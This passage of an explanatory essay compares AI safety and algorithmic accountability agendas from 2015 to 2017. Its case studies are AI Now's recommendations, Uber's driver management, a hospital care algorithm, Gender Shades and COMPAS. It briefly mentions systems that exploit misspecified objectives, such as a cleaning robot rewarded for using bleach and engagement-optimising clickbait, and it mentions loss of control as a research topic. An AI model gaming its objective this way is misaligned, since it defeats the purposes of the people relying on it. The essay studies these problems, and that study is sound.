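2. Companies should test systems for bias and errors before release.
3. Companies should keep monitoring them afterwards, in different communities.
4. Researchers and policymakers should study AI in hiring and in the management of workers.
5. The field needs standards for tracking where training data comes from and how people use it.
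6. Research on bias should go beyond a narrowly technical approach.
7. The field needs strong standards for auditing systems in use.
8. Companies, universities and conferences should publish figures on how many women and minorities take part in AI research and development.
9. The industry should hire experts from outside computer science and give them power over decisions.
10. Ethical codes should come with oversight and ways to hold people accountable.

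None of the 2017 report's ten recommendations is for a specific new law, perhaps because the writers expected little from the new administration. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Report 2018* (2018) made government regulation its first recommendation.

### What counted as AI, and what counted as bias

Campolo and colleagues used "AI" for a broad group of technologies, "from early rule-based algorithmic systems to deep neural networks", whereas Amodei and colleagues had written only about machine learning. The broader definition includes hand-written benefits formulas. It suits a report about institutions, because losing home care to a formula does the same harm whether or not the formula was trained on data. But it is less precise, since a test designed for a neural network may be useless for a list of rules.

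The more important choice was to use "bias" in its normative sense, common in law and everyday speech, of prejudice or unequal treatment. In statistics, the word means a systematic error. For example, a face recognition program that has learned mostly from pictures of one racial group will make more mistakes on others. Campolo and colleagues warned that people discussing technical systems may be tempted to keep to the statistical sense, or may have an interest in doing so, because it sounds neutral.

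A system can be free of statistical bias and still be biased in the normative sense. Suppose that a firm's managers promoted 30% of the men and 15% of the women, although the women had done equally good work. A tool trained on all the promotion records might predict the managers' decisions perfectly. It would make no error in the statistical sense, and more data of the same kind would not change its answers, but it would repeat the managers' prejudice.

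Campolo and colleagues chose the normative sense of bias, so measurement alone cannot settle every question about it. Someone has to judge that 15% is unjust, and people will disagree about harder cases. They would still disagree about those cases if everyone used the statistical definition, which does not cover them.

### Harm without a rejected applicant

Both examples so far involve a decision about a person. At a conference in the same month as the report, Solon Barocas, Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach argued in *The Problem with Bias* (2017) that such decisions were only half the subject. An *allocative harm* occurs when a system denies a group a resource or an opportunity, such as a loan or a job. A *representational harm* occurs when a system reinforces a group's low standing, for example by repeating a stereotype or an insult, even if nobody suffers a measurable loss. The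 gorilla label is a clear case of representational harm in which nobody was refused a service.

Campolo and colleagues cite this paper only in a footnote, but one of their main examples, word embeddings, shows how the two harms connect. Word embeddings represent each word based on the words that appear near it in a large body of text. Researchers found that the models associated "female" with "receptionist" and men's names with engineering. This association is a representational harm if it appears in search results or translations. If a company uses the same model to sort job applications, and it ranks women lower for engineering jobs, the harm is also allocative.

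The distinction broadened the subject beyond discrimination law, which mostly concerns decisions about things such as jobs, housing and credit. Representational harm is also harder to test for. An auditor can count how many women a hiring tool rejects, but has no obvious way to measure how much stereotyped search results affect what a girl thinks she can become.

### Black boxes in courts and welfare offices

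The first recommendation uses "black box" to cover more than systems whose workings nobody can follow. Campolo and colleagues included "unreviewed or unvalidated" models that an agency gets ready-made, licenses from a vendor or builds itself. These models are black boxes mainly because no outsider has checked them. Idaho's Medicaid formula would have counted as a black box while the state kept it secret.

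At a minimum, the systems agencies use should be open to public auditing, testing and review. The text does not settle whether an agency may use a neural network that outsiders have tested thoroughly but nobody can explain. The institute's announcement calls for systems that are accountable through "validation, auditing, or public review", which suggests that the agency may. In the same announcement, Whittaker said that core institutions should stop using black boxes "until we have methods for ensuring basic safety and fairness", so the demand is for a moratorium rather than a permanent ban.

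Campolo and colleagues singled out public agencies because of due process, the principle that the state must follow fair procedures when it takes away people's liberty or property. Defendants have to be able to challenge the evidence against them, but some courts had stopped them from doing so to protect a vendor's trade secrets. Unlike a bank customer, who can at least try another bank, a defendant who distrusts the software can't choose another court.

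The obvious objection is that without the software, agencies would go back to relying on officials, who are also biased and don't always know their own reasons. The report itself mentions a study by Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and others, which found that judges could use an algorithm to jail fewer people before trial. If the study is right, a moratorium would keep some people in jail unnecessarily.

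The report gives two answers to this. The first is that the accuracy of such tools is hard to measure, because only defendants whom judges release have the chance to commit another crime. If judges detain 400 of 1,000 defendants, the records show how the other 600 behaved but not what the 400 would have done. The second comes from the legal scholar Sandra Mayson, who asked what level of risk justifies jailing someone who has not been convicted, a question that a more accurate score doesn't resolve. Neither point shows that judges do better without the tools, so the case for a moratorium depends largely on the right to challenge a decision.

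### Trials before release and monitoring afterwards

The second recommendation is that companies run "rigorous pre-release trials" and publish the methods, assumptions and results, with a record of versions. The ACM had only encouraged publication. The FAT/ML template would have allowed the grocery chain not to disclose its first hiring tool, which rejected 27% of good female candidates. Under the AI Now recommendation, the chain would probably have to disclose that failed version too.

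The trials are meant to ensure that systems "will not amplify biases and errors", which is a low standard if read literally. If the chain's recruiters were already rejecting 27% of good female applicants before they had any software, the tool would make that rate permanent without amplifying it. This can't have been the intent, since the report elsewhere objects to systems that merely reproduce inequality, but a company's lawyer could argue that the tool meets the standard.

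Companies also had no standardized methods for running such trials, as the AI Now Institute conceded in its announcement, and the seventh recommendation called for something close to them. Regulators decide what counts as a pass in drug trials, but here the companies would have had to decide, at least at first.

Monitoring after release is meant to catch problems that a trial misses. Campolo and colleagues describe mapping apps that send some drivers on indirect routes to spread out traffic. The app can't detect when one of those drivers is taking someone to the hospital in an emergency. A company could simulate millions of trips and find that the software shortens the average journey, without learning anything about that driver.

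### Why better software may not remove the bias

The sixth recommendation warns that seeking a one-time technical "fix" for fairness risks oversimplifying social systems. The clearest example is predictive policing, in which software uses past crime records to suggest where officers should patrol. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group found that PredPol, a widely used program, would have sent more police to neighborhoods of color in Oakland, California.

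In a simplified example, residents of two districts commit equally many drug offenses, but the police have patrolled the first district twice as heavily and recorded 200 offenses there, against 100 in the second. The software therefore sends 20 of the city's 30 patrols to the first district. If every patrol finds five offenses, the new records show 100 in the first district and 50 in the second. The ratio is again two to one, so the prediction appears to have been right.

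More data from the same patrols would repeat the mistake. An engineer could make the software divide the patrols equally, but would first have to know that the districts are alike, which the police records can't show. The Oakland researchers used a national drug-use survey to find out what the records left out.

Their study was itself statistical, so it supports the recommendation as worded, to go beyond "a narrowly technical approach". Whittaker went further in the announcement, saying that bias "is not something that a technical 'fix' can address". That is true of the patrols, where the remedy has to include changes to how the police work, but less so of a face recognition program that fails on dark skin because its makers used too few pictures of dark-skinned people. Fixing that program still raises Nabil Hassein's question of who benefits.

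Campolo and colleagues want computer scientists to work with and listen to people who know the history of each field, such as education or criminal justice, but they don't describe what would count as success. A company could say it had followed this sensible advice after hiring a sociologist and holding meetings. The ninth recommendation partly addresses this problem by asking for outside experts to have decision-making power.

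### Power at work

The 2015 research priorities included the question of which jobs machines would take over. Campolo and colleagues covered that debate, including an estimate that the United States lost between 360,000 and 670,000 jobs to robots from 1990 to 2007. They thought researchers had paid too little attention to people who keep their jobs and are managed by software.

Uber was their main case. Its drivers had about 15 seconds to accept a ride and did not see the destination, so they could not avoid short, unprofitable trips. The company also knew from economic research that taxi drivers tend to set a round earnings target for the day and stop when they reach it. When Uber wanted more cars on the road, it messaged drivers that they were close to such a target. Drivers did not know they were part of a large behavioral experiment until the *New York Times* reported it.

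Other companies sold software that gave ordinary offices and shops similar control. Veriato's software recorded workers' emails, chats and browsing and scored their messages for negative feelings, which Veriato took as a sign that a worker might soon quit. Scheduling programs predicted when customers would come and let stores call in staff at short notice. Oregon's legislature had just voted to require large employers in retail and some other industries to estimate each worker's schedule at least seven days ahead.

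Uber wanted its drivers to stay on the road, and the messages served that purpose, so none of this is an accident as *Concrete Problems* defines the term. A perfect proof that the software met its specification would not have helped the drivers, because Uber wrote the specification. Campolo and colleagues concluded that unions and workers should help design such platforms and have a say in whether employers monitor workers at all.

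The 2017 report acknowledged that managers had watched and timed workers long before AI. It argued that a company could now use data to find each driver's weaknesses, whereas earlier managers had relied on general theories about workers. The Uber example only partly supports this, because the daily target came from such a theory.

### Who builds the systems

The eighth recommendation concerns who works in AI. Campolo and colleagues reported that women made up about 18% of computer science graduates in the United States but 11% of computer engineers. African Americans and Hispanics were 27% of the population but held 11% of jobs in the technology sector. Neither the 2015 priorities nor *Concrete Problems* discusses this subject.

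The figures show unequal access to well-paid work, which is reason enough to publish them. The report also claims that developers' interests and experiences "will necessarily be reflected in the AI they create". This is plausible where a team fails to notice that its product works badly for people unlike its members, but the evidence in the report is mostly historical. The AI Now Institute was more careful in its announcement, writing that the lack of diversity is "most likely" having an effect.

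One study that Campolo and colleagues cite suggests another cause. Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker ran a neutrally worded advertisement for science and engineering careers, and more men than women saw it. They traced the difference to ad prices. Young women are a sought-after audience, so showing them an ad costs more, and a system built to save money showed it to men more often. A more diverse team of programmers might have noticed this sooner but would not have changed the prices.

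### Registries, police cameras and weapons

The rights and liberties theme covers what governments do to people they regard as a threat. Campolo and colleagues began with the Book of Life, a registry that IBM helped apartheid South Africa build between 1967 and 1983 to classify people by race. It never worked properly, but the government used it to move people into segregated neighborhoods. The registry might have failed a technical evaluation, although it served its political purpose.

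The AI Now 2017 Report's modern examples include a Palantir system that gave US immigration agents access to records of people's schooling, family, phone calls and workplaces. They also include a program from Axon, the maker of the Taser, which offered police departments free body cameras and planned to analyze the video with machine learning. According to the report, relying on private companies makes both harder for the public to oversee.

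The report's discussion of weapons overlaps with the 2015 research priorities. Campolo and colleagues discussed two scholars, Heather Roff and Peter Asaro, who both wanted strict limits on AI in weapons. Roff argued that commanders may be unable to know how a weapon that learns will respond in battle, a problem Amodei and colleagues would have called distributional shift. Asaro asked how an armed police robot would recognize that a person was cooperating, especially someone from a vulnerable group.

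### What the 2017 report leaves out

Campolo and colleagues do not discuss superintelligence or the possibility of people losing control of an AI system. They draw their clearest boundary in the part on ethics, where they distinguish the ethics of AI from "machine ethics", which is about how an artificial being should behave, as in Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. They say they are "mostly concerned" with the effects of AI on society and the choices of its designers and users. The question of how a machine could acquire human values, which Russell, Dewey and Tegmark had listed as a research problem, falls largely under machine ethics.

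Campolo and colleagues knew of the work on AI safety. The AI Now 2017 Report's list of recent ethical codes includes the Asilomar AI Principles, which the Future of Life Institute published in 2017 and which discuss superintelligence at the end. The report does not comment on that part. It criticizes all the codes, including the ACM's, for relying on industry to adopt them voluntarily, rarely mentioning inequalities of power and providing little means of enforcement.

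The report treats misspecified objectives as a problem for managers. It repeats advice from three economists and computer scientists that companies should not focus too narrowly on easy targets, because a system told to increase engagement on social media may produce clickbait. This is the same mistake as rewarding a cleaning robot for using bleach. The suggested remedy is to use more varied data, keep long-term goals in mind and ask employees what worries them. The report does not call for research into why systems exploit a bad target or how to build ones that don't.

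The mapping app is similar. It explores by trying out routes on real drivers, and Amodei and colleagues had asked how a system can explore without doing serious damage. Campolo and colleagues criticized the practice because the drivers had not agreed to take part and had little chance to object. An app that kept detours within a safety engineer's limit could still be experimenting on drivers without their consent.

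### A research domain called safety

The announcement of the 2017 report, however, lists "safety and critical infrastructure" as the last of the AI Now Institute's four core research domains, while the report itself has ethics and governance in that place. On its website, the institute explained that errors and blind spots become more dangerous as AI enters hospitals and the power grid. Amodei and colleagues had also used a power grid as an example.

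The domain was still one of the institute's four research areas in 2018, but neither the 2017 nor the 2018 annual report gave it its own chapter. The 2018 report did discuss the death of a pedestrian hit by one of Uber's self-driving test cars in Arizona that March. An AI safety researcher would have asked why the car failed to recognize a woman pushing a bicycle across the road, but the institute was mainly concerned that companies were testing unfinished systems on people who had never agreed to the risk.

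## What the documents share and where they differ

Writers on both sides worried about harm that nobody meant to cause. Amodei and colleagues made the lack of intent part of their definition of an accident. *Principles for Accountable Algorithms and a Social Impact Statement for Algorithms* tells developers to plan for "unintended consequences", and Campolo and colleagues warned that a hiring model can reinforce inequality without its designers intending or even knowing it. Both sides also saw benefits in the technology. Amodei and colleagues expected AI to be "overwhelmingly beneficial", and Campolo and colleagues, who were much more critical, thought that at its best it could reduce people's biases.

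The documents' goals sometimes required the same tools. The FAT/ML document asked developers to communicate the margin of error for each decision. That requires a well-calibrated system, one that is right about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence, for example. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposed an experiment to keep speech recognizers well calibrated even on unfamiliar accents. So a grocery chain that wanted to report how sure its hiring tool was about an unusual applicant might have needed a method that safety researchers were still trying to find.

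### Ten problems in five agendas

The table below shows how the documents treat ten problems. The open letter shares a column with the research priorities because its signers left the examples to that document. The AI Now column covers the 2017 report, which builds on the 2016 report.

"Central" means the writers made the problem a main heading, principle, recommendation or research topic. "Handed to others" means they acknowledged the problem but left it to other people. "Jobs" covers work that machines take over or change, so a biased hiring tool belongs under discrimination. "Who builds AI" covers whether women, minorities and experts from other fields take part.

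| Problem | 2015 letter and priorities | Concrete Problems | FAT/ML | ACM | AI Now 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Absent | Handed to others | Central | Central | Central |
| Privacy | Central | Handed to others | Handed to others | Mentioned | Central |
| Jobs | Central | Handed to others | Absent | Absent | Central |
| Weapons | Central | Handed to others | Absent | Absent | Mentioned |
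| Security | Central | Handed to others | Mentioned | Mentioned | Mentioned |
| Explanation | Absent | Handed to others | Central | Central | Central |
| Misspecified goals | Central | Central | Absent | Absent | Mentioned |
| Loss of control | Central | Mentioned | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Redress for those harmed | Mentioned | Absent | Central | Central | Central |
| Who builds AI | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Central |

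Some of these cells are judgment calls. A generous reader could change the first one to "mentioned", because *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* includes the sentence about income gaps along lines of race, class and gender. Redress counts as mentioned in the same column only because of the questions about liability for driverless cars and weapons. The FAT/ML and ACM documents mention security only as a concern that people might use what an audit reveals to manipulate the system.

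No problem is central to all five agendas. Discrimination, explanation and redress are central to all three accountability documents but to neither safety document, while misspecified goals are central only on the safety side. Privacy and jobs are central to one document from each side, the 2015 priorities and the 2017 AI Now report. These are the two broadest agendas, and both call for several disciplines to work together.

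Those two agendas each make six of the ten problems central, but Russell, Dewey and Tegmark left out discrimination and Campolo and colleagues left out loss of control, each a main concern of the other side. Amodei and colleagues had the narrowest agenda, with only one central problem in the table, but they acknowledged both discrimination and loss of control. The number of central problems in an agenda is therefore a poor guide to which problems its authors knew about.

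The FAT/ML and ACM columns differ in only one row, privacy. Both groups were thinking of software that makes decisions about people, which may be enough to explain the match.

### Handovers, time limits and silences

Six of the seven handovers in the table are by Amodei and colleagues, who pointed readers to other work. They cited six papers on fairness. For abuse, they cited the 2015 open letter on autonomous weapons by AI and robotics researchers. For economic effects, they cited Carl Frey and Michael Osborne's study of which jobs computers might take over, which the 2015 priorities also cite.

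In some cases the "others" included themselves. Two of their four references on transparency are to work by Chris Olah, and Jacob Steinhardt had co-written one of the six papers they cite on security. They were deciding what belonged in one paper, and clearly didn't think these topics were unimportant or only for other people to work on. The same may be true of fairness, although none of them had written any of the fairness papers they cited.

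It is easy to leave a problem to another field, however, because nobody there has to accept it. Fairness researchers were already busy with their own questions and had not agreed to take over whatever the safety researchers left. The FAT/ML document was vaguer still about privacy and experiments on people. It gave no references on either subject, so a product manager who wanted to follow its advice would have had to find the literature alone.

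Other exclusions concern time frame. Amodei and colleagues avoided arguments about superintelligence, and the AI Now organizers kept to the near term. These limits show what each group thought it could usefully study then, but they are weak evidence of what it expected to matter later. Both groups claimed lasting importance for their work. Amodei and colleagues expected the same technical problems to become more important as systems grew more capable. Campolo and colleagues called bias "long term and structural", with its own history in education, healthcare and criminal justice. The first argument would lead a student to test more powerful systems, and the second to read about the history of policing.

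Russell, Dewey and Tegmark set out both short-term and long-term research priorities. The short-term priorities include economics, law and ethics as well as computer science, but the long-term ones consist entirely of verification, validity, security and control. A reader of the long-term half would get the impression that advanced AI is a problem for engineers and mathematicians. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark surely didn't believe that jobs and laws would stop mattering once machines surpassed people, and they may have thought that the short-term questions already covered those subjects.

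The remaining exclusions are topics the documents don't mention. How much an omission shows depends on whether the writers had room for the topic and a reason to think of it. The FAT/ML guide is short and meant for people who build commercial and government software, so its writers had neither in the case of weapons. The omission of misspecified goals is more surprising, because a hiring tool that predicts the wrong thing is a problem for those same people.

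The two broad agendas had room to discuss the problems they left out. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark even mentioned the citizens of Qatar, and Campolo and colleagues wrote more than 35 pages with over 190 footnotes. Their silence doesn't prove that either group dismissed the missing problem. But both surveyed at length what might go wrong with AI and saw no need to explain the gap, whereas Amodei and colleagues explained theirs. Campolo and colleagues came closer to an explanation when they set aside machine ethics.

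Four of the five agendas do not discuss who builds AI. This is the only problem in the table that concerns the makeup of the writers' own profession, which may be why most of them overlooked it.

### Bad designs and bad incentives

The writers also disagreed about why harm happens, though often less than it seems. Campolo and colleagues noted that developers often train medical software on data from clinical trials, which have historically included too many white men, even for diseases that mostly affect women or people of color. In the scheme of Amodei and colleagues, the training data is poorly chosen, and the software should detect that a patient is unlike those in the data and request a doctor's input.

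All three accountability documents ask for records of where the data came from, but Campolo and colleagues' interest in history also raises the question of why the trials left these patients out. A hospital could use all of these remedies at once. Software that requests human help protects patients now, and better trials would reduce how often it needs that help.

The explanations conflict when somebody profits from the harm. Campolo and colleagues wrote that "bias can also be profitable", since insurers and lenders have long made money by serving the least risky customers and leaving vulnerable people behind. Better software could let a lender do this more precisely. Amodei and colleagues, by contrast, had warned that even small accidents could cause "a justified loss of trust in automated systems", which gives developers their own reason to prevent accidents.

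*Concrete Problems* asked researchers for new methods. That makes sense if developers lose money when their systems do harm, because then what they mostly lack is the knowledge to prevent it. But a lender that profits from turning people away may have no use for a fairer method until a law or a public scandal makes the old one expensive. Campolo and colleagues therefore asked for new incentives as well as new ways to check that lending is fair.

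The FAT/ML principles fall between these positions. They rely on developers willing to look for problems and outsiders able to check the results, so their main remedy is disclosure, which works best on companies that care about their reputation. The ACM council also addressed regulators, and the 2017 AI Now report addressed public agencies.

The 2015 priorities don't fit neatly under either explanation. In the part on robust systems, harm comes from mistakes such as a wrong requirement, but in the part on the economy, people lose their jobs because the machines work well, and the possible remedies include changes to taxes and the minimum wage. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark listed criteria for judging a policy, including whether it could be enforced and whether it would stifle desirable technology. They offered these as questions for researchers and recommended no particular policy.

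### People and papers in common

The two sides knew of each other's work. Amodei and colleagues cited fairness papers, including one by Ifeoma Ajunwa and others on disparate impact in hiring. To show how few legal limits employers face, Campolo and colleagues cited a study of workplace surveillance that Ajunwa wrote with Kate Crawford and Jason Schultz. Amodei and colleagues also thanked Blaise Agüera y Arcas for discussions. Campolo and colleagues cited an article he wrote with two others, which compares software said to recognize criminals by their faces with the discredited theory that facial features reveal character.

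There are similar links to the 2015 priorities. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark thanked the law professor Ryan Calo and Heather Roff, who writes on the ethics of war, and cited both along with Peter Asaro. Campolo and colleagues also relied on Roff and Asaro when they discussed weapons two years later. Their definition of AI begins with the textbook by Russell and Peter Norvig, which is the source of the vacuum cleaner example in the 2015 priorities.

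These links are only weak evidence of influence. An acknowledgment may reflect months of collaboration or one email, and a citation doesn't show that the cited work changed the authors' plans. Most of the fairness papers that *Concrete Problems* cites are about technical methods, such as how to train a classifier that treats groups fairly, which is the part of the fairness literature closest to the authors' own field. The paper does not cite Barocas and Selbst's *Big Data's Disparate Impact*.

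Two of the documents also cite a paper by D. Sculley and colleagues, on the hidden costs of maintaining machine learning systems, to make different points. Amodei and colleagues used it to argue that the guarantee that such systems work is very fragile, because it holds only for data like their training data. Campolo and colleagues cited it for the point that a system that is costly to maintain may have biases that are hard to find and remove.

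Google employed Whittaker, three *Concrete Problems* authors, and Cong Yu, who helped write the FAT/ML principles. Their shared employer doesn't show that they worked together or that Google approved of everything they wrote. Only *Concrete Problems* thanks its authors' team at Google for encouraging them to publish.

The closest connection is among the accountability documents. Barocas helped write the FAT/ML principles and contributed to both AI Now reports, the second time as an editor. This may be one reason discrimination, explanation and redress are central in both columns, although the ACM council chose the same three problems. The documents still disagreed about individual responsibility. The FAT/ML principles told companies to appoint one person to answer for a system's effects, while Campolo and colleagues wrote that approaches to AI ethics were failing partly because "they rely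 on individual responsibility". Barocas could reasonably have supported both positions, since advice to a product manager has to start with what a single company can do.

Nobody played a similar role between the two sides. Barocas and Crawford came close to the subject of safe exploration in a 2016 paper, written with three colleagues, about AI systems that experiment on the public. The mapping app example comes from that paper. But none of the nine people who wrote the 2015 priorities and *Concrete Problems* helped write the FAT/ML principles or the 2017 AI Now report.

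## Whether algorithmic discrimination counts as an AI accident

Amodei and colleagues left fairness to other researchers, yet much discrimination seems to fit their definition of an accident. The looser version of that definition covers any system that produces "harmful and unexpected results". The stricter version also requires a mistake by the developers, such as choosing the wrong objective function or being careless about the learning process. Both versions cover a robot that breaks a vase, but software that treats two races differently may fit only the looser version if its developers did nothing obviously wrong.

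Whether algorithmic discrimination counts as an AI accident depends heavily on the details. Three well-known cases show this: a program that picks hospital patients for extra care, programs that analyze faces, and a score that predicts whether defendants will reoffend.

### Cost in place of illness

Many US health systems run programs that give patients with complicated needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places in these programs are expensive, so hospitals buy software to predict who will need the most care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) used data from a large academic hospital to study one of the most widely used products. They had its scores for 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients, the data behind the scores, and the patients' later medical records. Outside researchers usually lack such access and have to guess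 how a commercial program works from its outputs.

The hospital automatically selected patients who scored above the 97th percentile. At that cutoff, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to be selected. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. In the simulation, the Black share of the selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

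The software predicted how much each patient would cost in the following year, without using race. Its predictions were about equally accurate for both groups. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons. Poorer patients find it harder to travel to a doctor or get away from work, many Black patients distrust the health system, and some doctors treat them differently. The software could not distinguish patients who had gone without care from patients who didn't need it.

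In the 2016 scheme, this is a wrong objective, because the hospital wanted to find sick patients but the software predicted which patients would have high costs. More data would not have helped, since even a perfect forecast of costs would underrate the needs of Black patients. To test this explanation, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way, except that each predicted a different outcome. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total costs, 21.0% when it predicted avoidable costs, such as those from emergency visits, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions.

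Doctors corrected little of the bias. They reviewed patients who scored above the 55th percentile and could recommend them for the program. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores.

The manufacturer's reaction suggests it had not wanted this result. It repeated the analysis on its own data on nearly 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers on a new target that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

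Whether the result was "unexpected" is harder to decide. Obermeyer and colleagues considered cost a reasonable target, since the programs were partly meant to save money and the whole industry judged its products by how well they predicted cost. But researchers had known for at least two decades that the US health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Anyone who connected that fact with the software's use of cost as its target could have predicted the bias. If nobody at the company did, the harm was unexpected but foreseeable.

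### Faces the software got wrong

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, that guess whether a face is a man's or a woman's. About 80% of the people in one standard set of test photos and 86% in another had light skin, so a program could score well on either set while failing on people with darker skin. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore made their own set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European countries, and sorted the portraits by sex and skin tone.

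The programs misclassified between 20.8% and 34.7% of the darker-skinned women, but at most 0.8% of the lighter-skinned men. The averages hid most of this gap. Microsoft's program was right about 94% of the time overall, which might have satisfied a customer who saw only that number.

The most likely explanation is that the developers had trained the programs on too few pictures of dark-skinned women, though the companies had not published their training data. Amodei and colleagues had listed "poorly curated training data" among the causes of accidents, and a program that still gives an answer when faces differ from those in its training data is a standard example of distributional shift. Unlike the hospital software, these programs had a sensible objective, so better data could fix much of the problem without anyone rethinking their purpose.

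In a follow-up study published in 2019, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini found that all three companies had quickly released new versions, whose error rates on darker-skinned women were 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points lower. They also tested programs from Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not covered, and found that these still misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of the darker-skinned women, months after newspapers had reported the problem at their competitors. Amazon's errors are therefore harder to describe as unexpected than IBM's, although the technical fault was probably the same.

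### A risk score that is fair by one measure

COMPAS is a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Its maker, Northpointe, based it on a 137-item questionnaire with no items about race. In May 2016, a month before *Concrete Problems* came out, the news organization ProPublica published an analysis of its scores in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants as medium or high risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 28.0% of Black defendants and 47.7% of white defendants as low risk. ProPublica concluded that the software was biased against Black people.

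Northpointe replied that ProPublica had used the wrong measure. Among defendants whom COMPAS rated as high risk, about the same share reoffended in both racial groups, so the rating meant the same thing regardless of race, a property called predictive parity. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) checked the Broward data and found that predictive parity held for the cutoffs that mattered. ProPublica's figures were also correct. Some critics preferred a cutoff score of 7 because they thought ProPublica's cutoff of 4 counted too many people as high risk, but the gap in error rates remained at 7.

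Chouldechova showed that this was not a coincidence. The two measures depend on each other through an equation:

FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

- p, the base rate, is the share of a group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people with a high-risk rating who reoffend.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders to whom the tool gives a low-risk rating.
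- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people who don't reoffend but get a high-risk rating anyway.

The equation follows from counting people. In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the tool correctly rates pN(1−FNR) of them as high risk. For every correct high-risk rating, there are (1−PPV)/PPV wrong ones, so the tool wrongly rates pN(1−FNR)(1−PPV)/PPV people as high risk. Dividing that by (1−p)N, the number who don't reoffend, gives the false positive rate.

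Suppose a tool has a positive predictive value of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.35 in each of two groups of 1,200 people. The groups differ only in their reoffending rates, which are 50% in group A and 40% in group B.

| | Group A (p = 0.5) | Group B (p = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 600 | 480 |
| Reoffenders with a high-risk rating | 390 | 312 |
| People who don't reoffend | 600 | 720 |
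| Non-reoffenders with a high-risk rating | 260 | 208 |
| False positive rate | 260/600 ≈ 0.43 | 208/720 ≈ 0.29 |

A risk assessment tool can be right about 60% of its high-risk ratings in each of two groups, and miss 35% of reoffenders in each, while people in group A who would never reoffend are one and a half times as likely to be rated high-risk as such people in group B. In Chouldechova's data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so any tool with equal predictive values for both groups would have had unequal false positive rates, unequal false negative rates, or both.

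An engineer could lower group A's false positive rate to 0.29, but if the PPV stayed at 0.6, the tool would miss 57% of the reoffenders in group A rather than 35%. The engineer could instead let the PPV differ, so that a high-risk rating meant a different probability of reoffending in each group. Somebody could object to either choice as unfair.

Chouldechova also worked out how the gap can affect punishment if a high-risk rating brings a harsher penalty. Among people who don't reoffend, the average difference in penalty between the groups is the gap in false positive rates multiplied by the extra penalty. If a high-risk rating adds 60 days in jail, people in group A who don't reoffend will spend nearly nine days longer there on average than their counterparts in group B.

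The disparity would arise even if the developers had chosen the right objective, collected flawless data and trained the model perfectly. On this disparity, COMPAS therefore falls outside the stricter version of the 2016 definition. It might fit the looser version, since few people in 2016 knew that the two measures conflict. Developers could hardly claim to be surprised after Chouldechova and several other researchers had published proofs of such conflicts. Chouldechova did not think mathematics could determine which measure mattered, because she saw fairness as "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

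COMPAS may still contain a mistake in what it was built to predict. Nobody can observe every crime, so the data record whether the police arrested or charged someone again. If officers watch Black neighborhoods more closely, as the Oakland patrol example suggests they might, part of the difference between 51% and 39% comes from policing. COMPAS would then have the same fault as the hospital software, with arrests standing in for crime as costs stood in for illness. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) analyzes both kinds of case and argues that extra information can make such tools worse. A defendant's address, for example, may help predict arrests because of where the police patrol, but reveal little about crime. The hospital researchers could replace cost with a better measure of health, but a developer of risk scores has no record of undetected crimes to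 use instead of arrests.

### Accident, choice or policy

The best argument for counting discrimination as an accident is that it can have the same causes and remedies as other accidents. The hospital researchers removed most of the bias they measured by changing the objective, as an engineer would change a robot's faulty reward function. Amodei had diagnosed the gorilla label as distributional shift. If safety researchers look for wrong objectives only in robots, they will miss faults they know how to find.

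Another argument for counting algorithmic discrimination as an accident is that industries often have procedures for investigating accidents. In *AI Accidents*, a policy brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, Arnold and Toner (2021) proposed that the US government collect reports of AI accidents and near misses, much as it does for aviation. Such reports would be useful when a hospital program is biased, because other hospitals may be using the same program or a similar one.

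Opponents can answer that much discrimination is intended or expected. Some governments want it. Arnold and Toner, for example, mention authoritarian states that use AI to discriminate by race or ideology. A company may also foresee a disparity and accept it because the fix is expensive or because, as the 2017 AI Now report pointed out, bias can be profitable. The company then has an incentive to call the result an accident, since outsiders who see that applicants were rejected can't tell whether managers discussed it beforehand.

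Calling algorithmic discrimination an accident doesn't have to excuse anyone. A driver who kills a cyclist while reading a text message has caused an accident and may still go to prison. But the word directs attention to what the designer expected, which US disparate impact law deliberately avoids considering. If regulators acted only on accidents, they would have to examine intent in every case.

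COMPAS is also hard to classify because its error gap need not come from a malfunction or from anyone's wish to harm. Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe argued in Lawfare in 2019 that some AI risks don't fit neatly under accident or misuse, and that analysts should also look at the structures around the technology. They had nuclear deterrence and cyber conflict in mind, but their argument also applies to COMPAS. The error gap depends on how often each group reoffends, or how often the police catch them, and it leads to time in jail when courts act on the scores.

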